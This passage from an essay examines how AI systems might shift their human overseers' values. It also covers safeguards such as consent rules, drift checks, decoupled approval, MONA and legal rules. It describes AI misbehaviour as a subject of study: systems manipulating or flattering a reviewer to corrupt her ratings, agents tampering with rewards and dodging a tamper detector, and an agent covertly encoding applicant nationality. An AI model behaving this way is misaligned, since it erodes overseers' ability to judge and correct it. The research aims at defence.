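Overseers may also work with one system for months. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people who used a chatbot over several sessions came to see it as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation, though they made that choice immediately after sharing. These are changes in impressions and preferences, not in values, but they could still affect oversight if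 an overseer starts taking her doubts about the system to the system itself instead of to a colleague.

Some of the findings about ordinary users probably apply to overseers. Like those users, overseers read a system's account of a case just before deciding, and nothing suggests that their role makes them less susceptible to what the account emphasizes. Shifts in their values can also do more damage, since one overseer's decisions may affect thousands of customers or become training data for the next model.

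The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. Participants in the experiments judged strangers' dilemmas and had nothing to lose by changing their minds, whereas the reviewer has professional experience, colleagues who may question her decisions, and perhaps a written policy. She also knows that her job is to check the system, while Teng's participants were not warned that a chatbot would try to persuade them. Much of her work may resemble the technical conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found few problems. But Lyu and colleagues used a model that is now well out of date, and newer systems may be more persuasive.

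The biggest unknown is the effect of repeated conversations. If each conversation slightly lowers the weight the reviewer puts on privacy, but the weight recovers completely within the hour, it could still be 0.7 after she has used the system for years. If each conversation permanently lowers it by even 0.001, it would be 0.5 after 200 conversations. An experiment that lasts half an hour, or that checks on people once after two weeks, can't distinguish between these possibilities.

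## What arrangements could make an overseer's consent count?

The reviewer's company has to choose safeguards without knowing how years of work with the system will affect her values. The easiest safeguards to put in place are rules about how the system may make an offer.

### Rules about the offer

One rule would forbid the system from suggesting changes to its overseer's values unless she asks. Without this rule, the system, which gains from the change, also chooses when to propose it, perhaps on a day when she is tired of refusing plans.

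The rule covers proposals, but a system can influence her without proposing anything. Rahman's chatbots recommended nothing, but people's priorities still shifted. The system could also prompt her to ask, for example by sending her plans that leak data until she wonders whether she is too strict. A rigid version of the rule would also keep useful news from her. If her refusals have kept a helpful app out of hospitals, she should hear about it, even if the news may lead her to give privacy less weight. It seems better to let the system report the results of her decisions, while someone else chooses which results it reports.

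If she does ask about the programme, the system should tell her how it expects her to change, as in enhanced consent for psychedelic treatment, and who gains. She can't allow for a conflict of interest that she doesn't know about. The system might tell her, for example, that 70 of the 200 plans she refused last year would pass at her new weights, and that the developer earns a fee for each plan that goes ahead. Her old marks are on file, so the company can independently check the count more easily than a prediction of how she will feel.

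### Waiting and going back

A waiting period guards against a yes given under a passing influence. A night's sleep might undo a shift as brief as the one Rahman and colleagues measured, but not the shifts Teng and Lyu still found after two weeks. Waiting also does little if she keeps working with the same system. The company could give her other work for a month, ask for her answer at the start and at the end, and go ahead only if she says yes both times. That still wouldn't help if her values had already shifted before she first asked.

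Reversible steps, which Ullmann-Margalit recommended, protect the reviewer only if somebody measures each step from her original weights, as the four cuts of 0.1 showed. The company also can't restore an earlier version of her, as an engineer can with a program, but it can hold back her decisions. During the programme, any plan that she passes but would have failed at 0.7 could go into a queue for a colleague to check. A plan marked 4 for privacy and 7 for usefulness would enter the queue once her weight fell to about 0.67. This fails if the queue grows so long that the colleague approves everything without checking, or if a plan is too urgent to wait.

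### Binding the later self

In a Ulysses contract, a person gives others permission to overrule them later. For example, some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives, which ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues published a British survey of people with the diagnosis. Of the 565 who gave written answers, 82% endorsed such directives, and most of these explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Those who rejected the idea cited practical problems and human rights concerns, or said that their thinking during an episode was valid. The survey did not measure how well the directives work.

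The main reason these people gave doesn't apply to the reviewer. They expect the episode to end and their usual judgement to return, but she isn't ill at 0.3, and her old weights won't return on their own. A contract that held her to 0.7 in her private life would let her past self overrule a competent adult.

A contract about her job is easier to justify. She could agree in advance that if her weight moves more than 0.1 from its starting point, she will stop giving final approval until her manager has looked into the change. This would let her keep her new values while customers still have a check that doesn't depend on those values.

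Such a contract can protect a mistake as well as a good standard, so it should expire, perhaps after a year. It also protects whatever values she holds when she signs it, so a system that had already brought her to 0.3 could offer her a contract to stay there. She should therefore sign before she starts working with the system, and her company should write the terms.

### Asking someone else

After the programme, the reviewer judges it by the values it gave her, but people whom the system has not influenced can judge it by other standards. They should see the original plans and the customers' complaints rather than a summary written by the system, which could influence them too.

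They also need to be asked the right question. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an overseer who asks a prediction market how useful each of an agent's steps will be. In their loan task, traders might notice that the agent's summary secretly encodes the applicant's nationality. They would then correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the trick. Similarly, a panel asked to predict whether the reviewer will be glad of the programme could truthfully answer yes even if the programme were brainwashing. The company should instead ask the panel whether the new weights would serve customers well.

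The company can also check for drift by having the reviewer rescore old plans. Before she first uses the system, she scores 40 of them, and someone else locks her scores away. Every few months she scores some of them again without seeing her first scores. Plans with very different marks and a total near the pass mark of 5 are the most informative.

| Marks for privacy and usefulness | At weight 0.7 | At weight 0.6 | At weight 0.5 |
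|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | 4.1, fails | 4.8, fails | 5.5, passes |
| 3 and 9 | 4.8, fails | 5.4, passes | 6.0, passes |
| 4 and 7 | 4.9, fails | 5.2, passes | 5.5, passes |
| 7 and 1 | 5.2, passes | 4.6, fails | 4.0, fails |
| 8 and 8 | 8.0, passes | 8.0, passes | 8.0, passes |

A fall from 0.7 to 0.6 reverses three of these five decisions. The last plan reveals nothing, since it scores 8 at any weight.

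If she gives each plan an overall score as well as separate marks, her manager can work out what has changed. Suppose she still marks the third plan 4 and 7 but now scores it 5.5 overall. Her weight on privacy must now be (7 − 5.5) / (7 − 4) = 0.5. If she instead marks it 6 and 7 and scores it 6.3, her weight is still 0.7, and she has changed either her idea of privacy or her beliefs about the plan.

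People are inconsistent even when nobody influences them, so a few reversals are weak evidence of influence unless most go in the same direction. Suppose nine of the 40 decisions change, eight of them from refusal to approval. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least eight of the nine would be from refusal to approval only about 2% of the time. This calculation is fair only if the set contains roughly as many borderline approvals as borderline refusals.

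The check has weaknesses. She may remember her old answers and repeat them, so the company should mix in unfamiliar plans that colleagues have matched to the old ones. A system that knew which cases were in the set could learn not to influence her judgement of those cases. Some sessions should come straight after she has worked with the system, to catch brief shifts, and others after a few days away. Her old answers may also go out of date as the law and technology change, or she may have learned something from customers, so drift is a reason to ask her what happened.

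The panel can drift too. If everyone at the company uses the same assistant, five colleagues may agree with the reviewer because it has influenced all six of them. The locked-away answers help because they stay the same. The company could also choose some reviewers at random to work without the system for three months. If only those who used it drifted, the system would be the likely cause. But a company with six reviewers would miss a small effect, and the news and their colleagues could still influence the reviewers working without the system.

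A realistic requirement is that the system offering the change has not shaped every member of the panel judging it, since complete independence is too much to ask of anybody. Customers could choose some of the panel, because their data is at stake.

### Separating the rating from the act

Decoupled approval, the training method that Uesato and colleagues proposed, applies a similar idea to feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

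Suppose a system can either present its plans plainly, which the reviewer would honestly rate 6, or flatter her, which she would honestly rate 3. Flattery puts her in a good mood, which adds 4 points to whatever she rates next. If she rates what the system has just done, flattery scores 3 + 4 = 7 and beats plain presentation, which scores 6. Now suppose the system flatters her half the time, and she rates an action chosen independently of what it has just done. Half of her ratings of each action get the extra 4 points, so plain presentation averages 6 + 2 = 8 and flattery averages 3 + 2 = 5. The 3-point gap is the same as in her honest ratings, so training favours plain presentation.

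Uesato and colleagues prove this more generally. They write the corrupted rating as d + c, where *d* is the honest rating and *c* is a bonus that depends on the situation but not on the action the agent asks about. The bonus then has no effect, on average, on what the agent learns.

In the simulated 3D world, agents that learned from ordinary rewards tampered in 78% of episodes. With an added penalty from a trained tampering detector, the figure was 84%. The penalized agents learned to move two blocks a little at a time, which often escaped the detector. The better of the two decoupled agents averaged 13.7 points on the intended task, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary agents and 14.8 for an agent whose rewards nobody could corrupt.

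The proof assumes that the supervisor's honest ratings are accurate, including about long-term consequences. This is demanding because she has to imagine the results of actions the agent never takes. The other assumption, that the bonus is the same for every action, can also fail. Suppose flattery adds 8 points, but only to ratings of flattery. If the agent flatters half the time, flattery's rating averages 3 + 4 = 7 and beats that of plain presentation. If it flatters one time in ten, flattery's rating averages only 3.8. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work when such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

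A change of values violates the assumption too. When the reviewer's weights swap, her rating of the useful plan rises by 2.8 and her rating of the private plan falls by 2.8, so there is no common bonus to cancel out. Her new ratings are also sincere, so the algorithm can't treat them as corrupted unless someone has decided that her old judgement is the true one. Decoupling is better suited to passing moods and altered records than to lasting changes in a reviewer's values.

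Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to affect future ratings, but it still has an incentive to sway the rating of its current step. So if the whole eight-week programme is a single step, the agent may gain by making it sound attractive, and MONA offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps too small to do unacceptable harm, but admit that this may be hard for a highly capable system. Agents trained this way may also perform worse, because they never learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand.

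*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a way to protect a program's learned values. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program forecasts how it would behave after training with that experience and after training without it. It scores both forecasts by its current values and discards the experience if including it would lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

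Their less successful variants are more relevant to the reviewer. Comparing the program's behaviour before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent the problem, because its values had already come to favour the change by the time its behaviour changed. The program had to look many steps ahead, much as the reviewer should ask where four small cuts will lead. Another variant dropped the check and kept the program's original model of reward fixed. It matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the original model contained errors. Similarly, under the full method, a program whose values already favour bad behaviour will accept experiences that encourage more of it.

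A company can't train a copy of the reviewer to see what happens, so it can only forecast from what happened to other people, which is less reliable.

### Standards that belong to a role

All these arrangements rely on somebody approving what the system does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its social role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They point out that developers already do something like this. When people rate chatbot replies for training, they usually judge whether a reply is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

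They suggest a good human assistant as the ideal for a general assistant. A good human assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, refuses to harm others, and lets the person's values grow without manipulating or restricting them.

This would help most with the claims that the reviewer can't waive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over AI systems copying their work, even if most users would enjoy the result. Customers could have a similar veto over certain uses of their data. Then, even if the reviewer lost all interest in privacy, the system would owe customers the same as before.

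But somebody still has to interpret the standard. The system could influence what the reviewer counts as private while the rule stayed the same.

People may also disagree about what the standard should be. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, relying on experts or being willing to state unpopular views. The answers averaged only 40 words, so people who left a value out didn't necessarily oppose it. Standards for reviewing data plans should also be easier to agree on than standards for a chatbot that does almost everything.

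Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of value change. In their account, a good assistant allows values to change through "normatively acceptable" exploration and reflection, so people would still have to negotiate what is acceptable. A role can protect customers from the reviewer's choice, but it doesn't settle whether the man whose assistant handles only his diet and reading should accept new values.

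### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address his situation more directly. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should limit how the systems do this. In their model, a system tries to improve a person's wellbeing over time, subject to constraints on how that person's preferences and beliefs develop.

One constraint is *reflective endorsement*:

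D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened over the period, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it. *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is at that point with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. This limit is meant to stop systems from satisfying momentary wants that people will regret.

The constraint can't detect endorsement that the system produced. After the programme, the reviewer is glad she enrolled, so *D* is close to zero. It would be just as low if the system had secretly changed her weights and she didn't mind when she found out. The constraint could even encourage more manipulation. If she still resented a half-finished change, the system could satisfy the constraint by continuing until she no longer resented it.

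Kanwal and Tran mention that a system could instead be required to win endorsement over a longer window. This would help if the window began before the change, when she could still object on the basis of her old weights. They also propose that, alongside this requirement, preferences at different levels should not conflict too much, the system should not make factual errors worse, and it should keep someone's options open when it is unsure what they want. The programme could meet the first two constraints, because a reviewer can hold consistent values and accurate beliefs with a weight of 0.3 as well as with 0.7.

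*Bounded influence* is the constraint most likely to stop the programme. It limits how far the person's average preferences may differ from what they would be under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap must stay below one limit at every moment, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within another.

Suppose the reviewer's weight would have stayed at 0.7 without the programme. The programme lowers it by 0.05 a week, so the gap is 0.05 after one week and 0.4 after eight. A limit of 0.1 would stop the change in the third week. Kanwal and Tran describe this limit as a cap on the speed of change, but their formula caps her distance from the baseline. This protects her better, because a cap on speed alone would allow any number of small steps.

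The budget works less well. Over eight weeks, the programme's gaps add up to 1.8. A single lasting shift of 0.05, which hardly affects her decisions, adds up to 2.6 over a year. A budget strict enough to stop the programme would eventually rule out the small shift too, even if she had chosen it. The formula also compares averages, so if a system were equally likely to push her weight up to 0.9 or down to 0.5, her expected weight would still be 0.7 and the gap would be zero.

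Kanwal and Tran present the model as a sketch and leave the limits, baselines and measures open. The reviewers who work without the system could supply a rough baseline. But the model doesn't account for permission separately, so a change the overseer asked for after a month's thought uses as much of the budget as one the system made without her noticing.

### Company rules and European law

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand,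 choose and act for themselves". The approach is based on helping people "pursue what matters to them".

This would count against a system that wore the reviewer down until she enrolled. It gives less guidance if she sincerely asks for the programme, because the programme would change what matters to her. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An overseer's request for new values would be a difficult case.

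The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is more specific about influence. It says Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or "bypass someone's rational agency". If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and help them see more wisely "by their own lights".

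These rules would exclude a programme that worked by secret conditioning, but probably not one that used honest arguments and disclosed everything. The reviewer has authority over her own weights but not over her customers' protection. Once the programme has changed her, "her own lights" could mean her old weights or her new ones.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding and has a narrower target. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Harm to other people counts, so the article could cover a system that tricked the reviewer into approving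 dangerous plans. It probably would not cover an open offer with a full forecast.

None of these provisions sets out when a person can validly consent to a change in their own values. The AI Act comes closest with a recital (an explanatory note before the law's articles) under which the ban on manipulation should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment, that follows medical standards, for example on explicit consent. But a clinician has professional duties towards the patient, whereas the system offering the reviewer its programme has a stake in how she will judge it afterwards.
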